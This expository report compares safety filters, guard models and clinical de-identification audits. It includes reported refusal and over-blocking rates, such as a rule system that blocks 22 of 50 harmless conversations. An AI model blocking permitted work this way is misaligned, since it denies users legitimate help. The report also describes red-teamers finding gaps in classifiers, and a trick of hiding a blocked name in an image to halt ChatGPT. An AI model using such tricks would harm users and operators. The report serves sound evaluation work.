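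Their first saving was a cascade in which a small classifier screens all exchanges and passes about 10% to one that costs three times as much. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer. It therefore adds almost no cost. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

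Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology, in which the first stage checks only whether the text is about biology.

The probe is hard to train because many harmful answers begin harmlessly. If training labels every word of such an answer as harmful, the probe learns to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest, so a low score on a harmless opening brought little penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens to stop one odd word from triggering an alarm. Each change reduced the share of harmful exchanges that the probe missed, and the two together worked best.

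The table compares four designs. The last column counts serious gaps that paid testers found in each one.

| Design | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Live queries refused | Serious gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
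| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version requires about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 design. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues measured the 2025 design again for the new study, it refused only 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, which suggests that the probe's main benefit was reducing computation.

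The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic in which the system ran in the background without acting on its decisions. It includes queries that the filter would have been right to refuse, so the false-alarm rate must be lower. Calculating the filter's precision would require knowing how many of the refusals were correct.

The final design may be harder to defeat than the intermediate ones, but the evidence is weak, because the testers found only one serious gap in it and two in the single classifier. Its improvement over the 2025 design is clearer. All four designs use trained classifiers, so the comparison cannot show how well a keyword filter would have worked alone or what it would have added to the classifiers.

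The probe and the separate classifier ranked suspicious exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and combining them reduced misses more than combining two separate classifiers did. This agrees closely with the hospital experiments on combined detectors. The probe and the classifier were trained on the same kind of examples, but only the probe could use the chatbot's internal calculations.

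### New topics, languages and policies

Filters will be used on topics that were not in their training data. Broyde and Joshi measured how this affects accuracy by training on some of their clinic-text scenarios and testing on the rest. They used the general-purpose version of BGE-Large, which had been 86.8% accurate on familiar scenarios. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar ones was about the same, at 87.0%, but on the worst scenario it was only 60%, which is close to guessing. They did not run this test on the version with further training, which had done much better on familiar scenarios.

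Specialist subjects are difficult for some general guard models. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests guards on financial, medical and legal content. One of them is Aegis Guard, a seven-billion-weight model that Nvidia released in 2024. The table gives the recall of one version of Aegis Guard when the threshold allows 1% or 5% false alarms.

| Content | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
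| All prompts | 43.5% | 75.4% |
| All answers | 34.0% | 69.4% |
| Medical prompts | 50.4% | 73.0% |
| Medical answers | 18.1% | 54.3% |

At the stricter setting, Aegis Guard missed more than four-fifths of the harmful medical answers. Even that setting would raise too many false alarms for a busy chatbot, since its 1% false-alarm rate is at least 20 times that of Anthropic's final system in live traffic. The comparison is rough because the test contains hard specialist questions and most live traffic does not. Aegis Guard is also an old model, so these figures are better evidence of how much the threshold matters than of what current guards can do.

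Changing the language causes similar losses. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on invented sentences in which a clue came just before the identifier. The filter's recall was 96% in English but between 71% and 83% in each of 11 other languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Turkish. As with the foreign names in the hospital tests, more varied training examples might recover some of the lost recall. Anthropic uses translated examples to try to prevent such losses.

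Some developers train a filter for one language instead. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a guard for Polish language models that combines three trained classifiers, for harmful, erotic and aggressive text, with a dictionary and patterns that block slurs, personal details and other banned phrases. The largest classifier was trained on more than 680,000 examples. The whole guard had 95% recall and 89% precision on neutral prompts, and 92% recall and 97% precision on prompts written to cause trouble. Because these scores are for the combined system, they can't show how much the hand-written part contributes.

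A filter can also do poorly because the company using it has a different policy from the company that built it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models with the filters that developers use to clean training text, including Hatebase (a list of hateful terms) and HateBERT (a trained detector of abusive language). In one part of the test, none of these training-text filters had flagged any of the 257,210 sentences, but each guard called between 3,921 (1.5%) and 10,800 (4.2%) of them unsafe.

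The guards flagged different kinds of content. Over two-thirds of the alarms from Meta's Llama Guard concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the older filters screens for. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. About three-quarters of the alarms from MD-Judge, an academic model, concerned toxic or unfair descriptions of people, the one area that the older filters also cover. In that area, MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences that both the word list and the trained detectors had passed.

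These counts measure disagreement between the systems, but they don't show which one was right about any sentence. Much of the disagreement comes from the categories each developer chose, just as Privacy Filter's categories keep it from flagging most hospital dates. More training on the same categories would not remove this disagreement. A company adopting one of these guards should first compare the guard's categories with its own policy, then measure recall and false alarms on its own traffic.

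## Audits of de-identification systems in use

A hospital that runs a filter unattended may have to show a regulator, an ethics board or its own patients that the filter works. "Auditable" can mean several things, and rules and trained models differ on only some of them, although people often say that an auditor can inspect rules but not a trained model.

| An auditor's question | What a rule-based detector can supply | What a trained detector can supply |
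|---|---|---|
| Why did it miss this item? | Usually a definite cause, such as a missing pattern or list entry | A probability below the threshold, and at best a guess at which words lowered it |
| Will the same text get the same result tomorrow? | Yes, if the rules, lists and software stay the same | Yes, if the weights, threshold and software stay the same |
| What else changes if someone fixes the error? | A comparison of old and new output, often with few changes | The same comparison, but retraining can change unrelated decisions |
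| How many errors remain? | An estimate from a checked sample | An estimate from a checked sample |
| Who approved the policy? | A signed-off list of what to mask, if the hospital keeps one | The same, along with the labelling instructions and the choice of threshold |

Rules have their clearest advantage on the first question. For *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two ophthalmologists checked 480 visit notes that Philter had processed. They found ten leftover identifiers: seven names of private clinics, two mistyped dates and an address. One of the dates had a doubled slash ("3//2019"), and a developer could quickly write a pattern to catch that error.

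The ophthalmologists also found that Philter had removed about six harmless words per note. They left these errors alone because of their "random nature". Philter's rules aren't random, and a developer could have traced each removal to its cause, but two careful readers saw no pattern in the output. A system can still be hard to predict as a whole even when each of its decisions can be traced.

### Whether anyone can read a large set of rules

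The 2020 version of Philter had 304 patterns and a safe list of about 195,000 words. An auditor could read all the patterns, but the effect of each one depends on which earlier patterns have dealt with the text. The patterns form more than 46,000 pairs, too many for anyone to check for interactions by reading.

Each entry in the word lists is easy to understand, but whether it is safe to leave in a note depends on the patient. "Long" and "May" are ordinary words in almost every note but surnames in a few. An auditor can see from the lists that both words are included, but not how many patients named Long or May the filter will expose.

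A rule set of this size is therefore transparent only in a limited sense. Someone who has found an error can usually find its cause, but can't tell from reading the rules how many errors there are.

### What a sample without misses proves

An auditor can measure a detector without understanding it, by checking a random sample and counting the misses. This is the usual defense of trained detectors, but it applies equally to rules.

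Suppose the sample contains no misses. If the detector misses a share p of all identifiers, the chance that n randomly chosen identifiers include no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is close to

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had an adverse event with a procedure, for samples of more than 30. If an auditor finds no misses among 300 identifiers, the miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. As calculated earlier, if notes have 20 identifiers each, the miss rate can be at most about one in 2,000 for 99% of them to come out clean. To show a rate that low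 with the same confidence, an auditor would need to check 6,000 identifiers and find no misses.

The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break:

- The 300 must be the right kind of item. A clean sample of 300 notes limits the share of notes with a leak, which is a different figure from the share of identifiers missed.
- The reviewers must notice every miss. If they find only 81% of them, the average for clinicians in the MIT deid study, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If they don't recognise a kind of identifier at all, as happened with local building names in Texas, no sample is large enough.
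- The items must be independent. If all 300 come from 15 notes, and each note tends to be all right or all wrong, the sample is worth little more than 15 items, and the limit is nearer 20%.
- The sample must resemble the text the hospital cares about. A mixed sample with two web addresses in it is almost no evidence about web addresses, and this year's notes may not resemble next year's.

### South London's psychiatric register

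The South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, one of Europe's largest providers of mental health care, gives researchers a de-identified copy of its records. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* (Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues, 2013) describes the de-identification system and an audit of it.

The software uses simple rules. For each patient, it takes the name, date of birth, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details from dedicated fields in the record. It generates the usual ways of writing each one, such as "20/08/1987" and "20th Aug 1987", and masks every match in that patient's notes. It also masks the details of relatives and close contacts. It has no general list of names, so it doesn't mask a name that isn't in the patient's record.

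In April 2012 the researchers compared 500 randomly chosen de-identified notes with the originals. The software had correctly masked 3,573 identifiers, missed 89 and masked 30 items it should have left alone, for a recall of 97.6% and a precision of about 99%. Of the 89 misses, 63 were misspellings and 26 were details that nobody had entered in the dedicated fields, such as nicknames.

A trained detector's errors could rarely be explained this completely, but the explanation didn't lead to a repair. The developers had known about both weaknesses before the launch, and the trust's committees had accepted them, reasoning that an isolated misspelling would not identify anyone and that only approved researchers would read the notes.

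The committees also had to decide what would count as a breach, because no standard existed. They defined a breach as three or more identifiers for the same patient, correct or misspelt. One of the 500 notes met this definition because it contained a misspelt surname, a postcode and part of an address.

Researchers usually read several notes about each patient, so the audit also covered about 20 consecutive notes for each of 50 patients. It found no breaches under the definition. However, one patient's notes contained what look like three identifiers: a prison reference number, a prison telephone number and a misspelt surname. The trust's list did not include prison details, and the software had no rule for them. The auditors had to read 12 notes to find all three, so a check of single notes would probably have missed the combination. Even if the result is counted as zero breaches, the upper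 limit on the breach rate is 6% of patients by the rule of three.

The trust gives an unusually good account of who approved its policy. An oversight committee, chaired by someone who has used mental health services, reviews every application to use the register. Approved researchers work inside the trust's firewall under a confidentiality contract, and the trust checks their searches every week. The same committee could oversee a trained detector, because none of these safeguards depends on the filter using hand-written rules.

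Fernandes and colleagues compared their rule-based software with a trained detector, MIST, on names in 20 notes. The rules had a recall of 88.5% and MIST 78.1%. This is weak evidence for rules, because MIST had only 50 notes to learn from and could not look up each patient's name in the record. All the researchers also worked for, or held honorary contracts with, the trust that owns the software.

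### San Francisco's certificate

The University of California, San Francisco, hired an outside auditor, the data forensics company ArcherHall, for its own filter, Philter. *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents for information extraction* (Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes how ArcherHall certified a new version of the filter.

In each of the audit's five rounds, ArcherHall took two million random notes that Philter had processed and searched them for more than 70 million personal details from the hospital's databases. Its staff then checked the matches by hand to see which were real identifiers. After each round, the developers used the results to improve Philter and supplied a new batch of notes.

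| Latest change to Philter | Identifiers found in two million new notes |
|---|---|
| Shifting dates instead of masking them | 3,900 |
| Catching patients' names that are also ordinary words | 848 |
| Adjusting birth dates of the oldest patients, and refining the name search | 380 |
| Catching names joined to numbers, partial addresses and telephone numbers, and workplaces | 112 |
| Removing names of towns with fewer than 30,000 people | 0 |

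The audit of Philter is the best available test of whether reading a system's rules can replace sampling its output. Philter's developers had written the rules and could inspect any of them, and the university's security panel also reviewed the system, but they still needed millions of processed notes to find out what it missed.

An ordinary labelled test set would not have been enough either. The first count of 3,900 leftovers is only about one for every 500 notes. At that rate, the developers' 18,000 labelled test notes would contain about 35. Precision and recall on those notes hardly changed between versions, while the audit's count fell to zero.

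To catch surnames such as "Long", the developers had Philter look up each patient's details in the hospital database and mask matching words that its grammar software labelled as proper nouns. On 100,000 notes, this repair caught 1,294 more name words but also masked 256 harmless ones, including "no", "none" and "baby". The main cause was bad database entries, so an auditor could have read the new rule and found nothing wrong with it. Another repair restored about 4,000 gene names that Philter had been deleting from the same notes because the grammar software labelled them as proper nouns.

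The database lookup also weakens the claim that rules always give the same result. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a patient's name, Philter may process the same note differently the next day. The same is true of the South London software. To reproduce an old result exactly, a hospital has to keep both the rules and a copy of the patient details as they were at the time.

The search found no remaining identifiers in two million notes, so by the rule of three, fewer than about 1.5 notes per million contain one, or at most about 195 in the full collection of 130 million. But this limit applies only to identifiers that the search could find. ArcherHall searched for details from the hospital's databases, and Philter had used one of those databases to decide what to mask, so both could miss a misspelt surname or an unrecorded nickname. Those two causes accounted for every miss in South London,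 so the true number of leaks in San Francisco is probably higher than the audit suggests. It would have been useful to have a separate team read a few thousand of the notes in full as well.

ArcherHall issued the certificate in 2021, five years after the work began. It covers this version of Philter at this university, for about 150 types of note, and the university must renew it every two years. Any change to the algorithm or new source of text requires another round of certification. That makes even a one-line repair expensive, which removes some of the practical advantage of rules over retraining. The ArcherHall employee who did the review also co-wrote the article, so the audit is less independent than the word "external" implies.

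Radhakrishnan and colleagues believed theirs was the only professionally certified system for free text. But Kocaman, Ul Haq and Talby report in *Beyond Accuracy* (2023) that their company, John Snow Labs, had a system that had processed more than a billion notes and that several organisations had independently certified. That system is a hybrid that includes trained models, so a filter does not have to be made only of rules to be certified.

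### What an expert has to document

The San Francisco certificate relies on both routes that US law allows. ArcherHall applied Safe Harbor to everything except dates, for which it used expert determination because Philter shifts dates instead of removing them. Philter moves all of a patient's dates back by the same random number of days, up to a year, so researchers can still see how long a treatment lasted. ArcherHall estimated that less than 0.025% of the 2.76 million patients in the collection, or up to about 690 people, were at risk of re-identification from these dates combined with public information, including social media posts.

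HHS requires an expert to document the methods and results that justify a finding of "very small" risk, and to give them to its Office for Civil Rights on request. HHS does not prescribe a method or a particular qualification, but the office would look at the expert's training and experience in an investigation.

According to the guidance, experts usually consider a detail riskier if it stays the same over time, if outsiders can find it in a source that also gives names, and if few people share it. Date of birth, sex and five-digit zip code together single out more than half of US residents, by one estimate the guidance cites. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the zip code single out about 0.04%.

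These requirements don't oblige a hospital to explain how the software reached any particular decision. The expert has to justify a conclusion about the data and the people who will receive them, so a hospital with a trained detector can meet the standard by sampling the detector's output. An explanation of each miss would help the developers more than the regulator. HHS does want hospitals to document which values in their data are identifying. It warns that acronyms known only to a few employees can lead to both missed identifiers and needless removals, and many examples later turned up in the Texas notes.

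When a time-limited certificate expires, data already released do not automatically lose their de-identified status. The expert considers whether future releases need different treatment. This is sensible for the hospital, which cannot recall data it has sent out, but better re-identification methods can later make old releases easier to re-identify without triggering a new review.

### Whether physicians recognised their patients

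An audit can also test the harm directly by asking people to identify patients from the processed notes. Meystre, Shen and colleagues did this at the veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City in *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?* (2014). They used discharge summaries from 86 randomly selected patients who had been in the acute medicine department one to three months before the study. A hybrid tool replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates. Nineteen physicians from the department then read the summaries in 188 interviews, and at least one senior physician and one trainee read each summary.

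None of the physicians correctly identified a patient. Three thought they recognised four patients in total, because of a diagnosis, treatment, procedure or scan, but in each case they gave the wrong name or could not remember one.

The result is reassuring about casual recognition by colleagues, who know more about the patients than most readers would, but it is not conclusive. By the rule of three, none in 86 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%. Many of the physicians may also never have met the patients in the summaries they read. Six of the 19 had spent only two weeks on the wards in the previous six months, and the three who thought they recognised someone were all among these six. None of the five senior physicians, who had worked there throughout, thought they recognised anyone.

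The surrogates probably helped too, by hiding any real names that the software missed. The physicians were relying on memory, and someone with a database and a reason to search it would have a better chance of identifying patients.

### The psychiatric notes that organisers stopped sharing

Harvard Medical School described the psychiatric evaluations in the 2016 competition as "fully de-identified". Identifiers were marked by hand and replaced with surrogates, which is among the most careful precautions used for shared clinical text, but researchers can no longer obtain the notes.

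Two sources give slightly different reasons why the notes were withdrawn. Heider and Meystre write that the notes were publicly available and then left circulation "due to privacy concerns". *Data Sets*, a web page from n2c2, which distributes the competition data, says only that "IRB limitations" prevent their use outside the original competition. An IRB, or institutional review board, is a US research ethics committee. The page gives the same reason for withholding part of a 2010 collection. Neither source mentions that an identifier leaked or that anyone recognised a patient.

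The withdrawal shows that a careful check by people did not settle whether the notes were safe to share, but it is not evidence that the annotators missed names. The personal details in a psychiatric history may be enough to identify someone even without a name. The distributors still share the 2006 and 2014 notes, which are less personal, but only with people who sign an agreement.

Other collections also remain restricted despite hand-checking. At least three experts independently reviewed the 2,434 nursing notes behind MIT deid, and several automatic tools also checked them. PhysioNet still releases the notes, as *Deidentified Medical Text*, only to approved users. Data holders usually combine a certificate or a perfect recall score with other protections.

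### What remains when every listed identifier is gone

Recall can't measure how much the rest of a note reveals about the patient. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* acknowledges this limit of its scores, noting that the remaining risk also depends on the text the filter keeps.

The largest recent study of this risk, *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at a New York hospital, after Philter had processed them. A small language model could infer a patient's sex from the notes more than 99.7% of the time. It also did better than chance on five other facts, including the patient's borough, the patient's type of insurance and the year of the note.

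Most of what the notes revealed about a patient's borough was in text that Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%, the model scored 82.8% when it predicted the borough from the original notes and 78.4% when it used the filtered ones. With only the diagnosis, it scored 58.6%.

Identifying an individual was much harder. At best, the inferred facts matched the right patient 0.34% of the time, which is 37 times the best rate from guessing the most common values. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rate would identify about 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, a widely shared hospital database.

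This estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes an attacker who already has a database of every patient in the study, which few outsiders would have. But the simulated attacker chose at random among the matching patients, without using other sources such as social media. Philter also misses some identifiers, so the notes probably still contained a few, which may explain part of the result. The diagnosis-only test avoids that problem, but it shows only that a diagnosis carries some information about a borough, which is far from enough to identify a patient by name.

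The New York and Salt Lake City results are compatible. At a rate of 0.34%, one would expect about 0.3 correct identifications among 86 patients, so finding none is unsurprising. Rates this low can be detected only in very large collections, where they can still affect many people.

Auditors need a test other than recall to measure this risk. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes one that produces a shortlist of possible patients for each document, which includes the right patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist is too short, the hospital withholds the document or removes more information from it. The paper compares this with guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner, which sets a risk threshold of 0.09, roughly the chance of picking the right person from 11. The guarantee depends on the simulated attacker, so a real attacker with better information could narrow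 down the possible patients further than the shortlist implies.

The risk also builds up over a conversation. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* simulated a clinician discussing one patient with a chatbot over several messages, none of which contains a direct identifier. Each message adds a detail, so fewer patient records fit the description. By the end, 79.9% of the simulated patients matched fewer than five records, a common threshold below which a group is considered too small to protect anonymity. Reaching that point took a median of seven details, or four when the rarest came first.

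The records were synthetic, and the same details would match more people in a larger population, so the 79.9% is not a reliable estimate for real hospitals. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of detector. A filter that checks each message separately could have perfect recall on each one and still let through a description that fits only one patient.

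## Filters in live AI and messaging services

Few companies publish audits of the filters in their AI products. Most of what outsiders know comes from users' complaints, journalists' tests and the companies' own studies.

### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It started an answer, then stopped, erased the text and showed an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza also caused it.

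Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the chatbot's output. In its tests, the names stopped ChatGPT in any context but caused no trouble for developers who reached OpenAI's models directly, so the block was probably in the software around the model.

The filter may have begun with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had named him among those found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers say he reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley had also publicly complained about an invented sexual harassment scandal. But Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

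OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said of Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". It did not say what the tool was, whether a person or a program had added the name, or how many other names were blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* therefore disputed Ars Technica's claim to know the reason. The Ars Technica reporter replied that the filter dates from the agreement with Hood, though his own article had said only that it "possibly" began then. The tests are good evidence that the filter matches fixed names, but explanations of why each name was blocked are mostly guesswork.

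A fixed match compares letters, so it can't tell one David Mayer from another. If 500 people share a name and users ask about each of them equally often, a block meant for one person is wrong 499 times in 500. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The New York Times describes a theatre professor of that name in Manchester who had trouble for years because his name matched an alias used by a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list. OpenAI would not say whether ChatGPT's block was connected to the professor's case.

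A narrower rule might block "Brian Hood" only near the word "bribery". It would not affect most other people with that name, but it would miss other false claims about him and block the true statement that he exposed bribery.

Someone reported the block on Mayer's name on Reddit on 26 November, and OpenAI had removed it by 3 December. Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT now answered that the name could refer to several people. But The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still caused errors. Hood's name had caused them since at least mid-2023, when Ars Technica first noticed the problem. An entry that a developer could delete in minutes may stay on a list for a year and a half if nobody with the authority to delete it has a reason to look.

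The block also gave outsiders a way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a blocked name in faint type inside an image could end a conversation without the user seeing why. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could stop ChatGPT from reading a page by putting such a name on it.

### Crisis messages at a telehealth company

Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, used a filter to find urgent messages from its patients (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023, *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*). The filter sent messages it flagged as urgent to crisis specialists without blocking any, and staff still read the rest as usual.

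The first stage was a list of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". Only messages containing at least one of them went on to the second stage, a logistic regression trained on 1,202 labelled messages. This model adds up weights for words and phrases of up to five words and converts the total into a probability.

To set the threshold, the developers asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and settled on 20. If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold rule given earlier implies masking or flagging anything with a probability above 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%. But the threshold that minimised total errors, counting each miss as 20 false alarms, was 1%.

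In October 2022 the system screened 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients. About one in 180 messages involved a crisis, such as possible suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. The table uses recall, which medical studies call sensitivity. The number of alerts is estimated from the published rates.

| Stage | Messages screened | Messages passed on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
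| Keyword list | 102,471 | 9,795 | 99.3% | 5.7% |
| Trained classifier | 9,795 | about 800 | 97.5% | 66% |

With keywords alone, the specialists would have received more than 300 messages a day, nearly all of them harmless. The classifier reduced this to about 26. Swaminathan and colleagues report a specificity, the share of harmless messages not flagged, of 97.0%. That figure appears to cover only messages that passed the keyword stage, because daily specificity across all messages was between 99.4% and 99.9%.

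The recall of the keyword stage is uncertain because the article gives two different counts of the crises that the keywords missed and does not explain the difference. The analysis of failures lists 17 missed crises, four of which contained no listed phrase and used wording such as "tired of being alive", "not exist" and "ER". But a table in the same article counts 28 crises among the messages that the keywords had rejected. The whole system found about 97% of known crises if the keywords missed four, or about 93% if they missed 28.

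Adding the missing phrases would be easy, and the developers had updated the list as they labelled messages. Removing the list would be riskier, because the classifier had trained only on messages that contained a listed phrase. The earlier test, on 481 labelled messages, could not have revealed keyword misses because its messages also all contained a listed phrase. Recall in that test was 99%, but specificity was only 12%. Many of the harmless messages came from patients who were about to report a crisis, so they were unusually hard to tell from messages that did report one. Hospital tools usually did worse on unfamiliar notes, but this system raised far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than expected from its test results.

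On a typical day, specialists dealt with half of the flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes. Before the system was introduced, responses to chat messages took over nine hours on average. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a median for flagged messages, the second is an average for chat messages in general, and there was no control group. Still, the gap is too large for these limitations to explain much of it. Specialists usually took a minute or less, and most of the remaining delay probably occurred because the program checked for new messages only every ten minutes.

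### Keywords, classifiers and chatbots

More recent studies of crisis detection have mostly left out keywords. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. A trained classifier screens users' messages and sends those with possible signs of suicide or self-harm to a language model for confirmation. If the model confirms the signs, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also offer help on its own.

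To find risky conversations the safety classifier had missed, the researchers had another language model read every conversation four times. It flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had already flagged 456 of them, and clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. If all 456 were risky, the classifier had found about 85% of the risky conversations in this group. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, leaving three conversations about self-harm without any.

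Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of 800 conversations. Clinicians had found no risk in 264 of those conversations, and excluding them raises the rate to about 0.6%. The second half of the sample had no complete failures, but this is weak evidence of improvement because clinicians reviewed only conversations flagged in at least three of the four readings, compared with at least one in the first half.

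One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognised it and offered help. No general keyword list would contain a private code. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports another signal that a word list would miss. In text conversations with human counsellors, people who wrote more than their counsellor were more likely to need an emergency intervention.

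General-purpose guards can also miss crises. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a prompted detector from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages. The detector found 99% of the crises, compared with 76% for a guard from Nvidia and 42% for OpenAI's moderation model. The general guards were not designed for every type of crisis in the test, and all but one of the researchers worked for Verily.

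Verily's filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless messages in the first set and 14% of those in a second set that Nvidia had collected. If crises were as rare as they were at Cerebral, about 40% of the filter's alarms would be correct at the 0.8% rate and about 4% at the 14% rate. Nelson and colleagues also conclude that people need to review the alarms.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent comparison of hand-written rules with a model's judgement, though in an experiment rather than a live service. Two trainee clinical psychologists defined four checks for a chatbot's replies, one of which requires a crisis resource when a user may be in danger. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, answers fifteen questions about the conversation, and an exact text match looks for the US emergency numbers 988 and 911. Fixed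 rules then decide what to do. The experiment compared this system with Llama applying the same written rules directly.

| Outcome | Fixed rules | Llama's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a crisis resource when the reply already had 988 or 911 | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed crisis alarms | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

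The exact match eliminated one kind of error. When the researchers asked Llama separately whether a reply contained a crisis resource, it also answered correctly for 54 of the 55 replies it had misjudged. So the model could recognise the number but had not applied the rule properly. The exact match works only for the United States and would miss a British helpline.

The fixed rules raised more false alarms because the system treats anything uncertain as dangerous. On 500 borderline but harmless health questions, it blocked 80 replies, added a referral to 364 and left only 56 unchanged. Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for real users.

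An update to the system also shows that a mixed design can be hard to repair. After the clinicians clarified their rules, the number of blocked replies in this test rose from 30 to 80. Applying the new rules to Llama's old answers changed only one outcome. Nearly all of the increase came from rewording the questions put to Llama to match the new rules, which changed its answers unpredictably even though the rules themselves were predictable.

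### Drug names and statistical doubt

Drug companies collect reports of side effects from many countries, a task called pharmacovigilance. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tests three checks on a language model that translated Japanese reports into English. The drug company GSK supplied the reports and funded the study. The study was a proof of concept on past records, so it shows what such checks can catch but not how they perform in daily use.

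Experts found drug-name errors in 59% of 210 translations by the model and errors in side effects in 66%, so its output needed checking. The model was small by today's standards, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past reports | Documents that don't belong, such as encyclopedia articles | Unrelated documents that resemble a report |
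| Drug dictionary | A listed drug that appears in only one of the two texts | Unlisted drugs, some misspellings, and the right drug with the wrong dose |
| Word-by-word uncertainty | In principle, any error the model is unsure about | Errors the model makes confidently |

The first check measures how far a document is from its nearest neighbours among past reports. Given one real report and one document that didn't belong, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. The check could help sort incoming documents for review, but it would be too unreliable to discard them automatically.

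The dictionary check lists the known drugs in the Japanese report and in the English translation, allowing for brand and generic names. If a drug is in only one list, a person or another program reviews the case. The check caught every invented drug name in a random sample of 20 cases. Even if all 20 had contained one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so the paper's claim to eliminate such errors is too strong. The check also misses a misspelled drug if the correct spelling appears elsewhere in the translation.

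The same method worked less well for side effects. Many terms had no match even in the human translations, probably because side effect names often contain ordinary words. Rules had similar trouble with locations in hospital notes.

The third check uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each word. Entropy is close to zero when the model gives one word nearly all the probability, and high when many words are about equally likely. Accurate translations had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, the opposite of what a reviewer would expect. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model was overconfident where it was more likely to be wrong. A reviewer who checked only the high-entropy passages could therefore have missed inaccurate translations.

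*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, found only six studies in this field on guardrails, documentation and similar support, including this one.

### What Amazon lets its customers edit

Commercial guardrails often combine rules with trained models. Amazon Web Services offers several filters to companies that run language models on its Bedrock cloud service, as its *Create your guardrail* explains.

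| Filter | How it decides | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Exact match with a profanity list or the customer's own list | The customer's own words, and whether to use the profanity list |
| Patterns | Match with a regular expression | The pattern, and whether to block or mask the match |
| Harmful content | Confidence scores for categories such as hate, violence and misconduct | How strict the filter is for each category |

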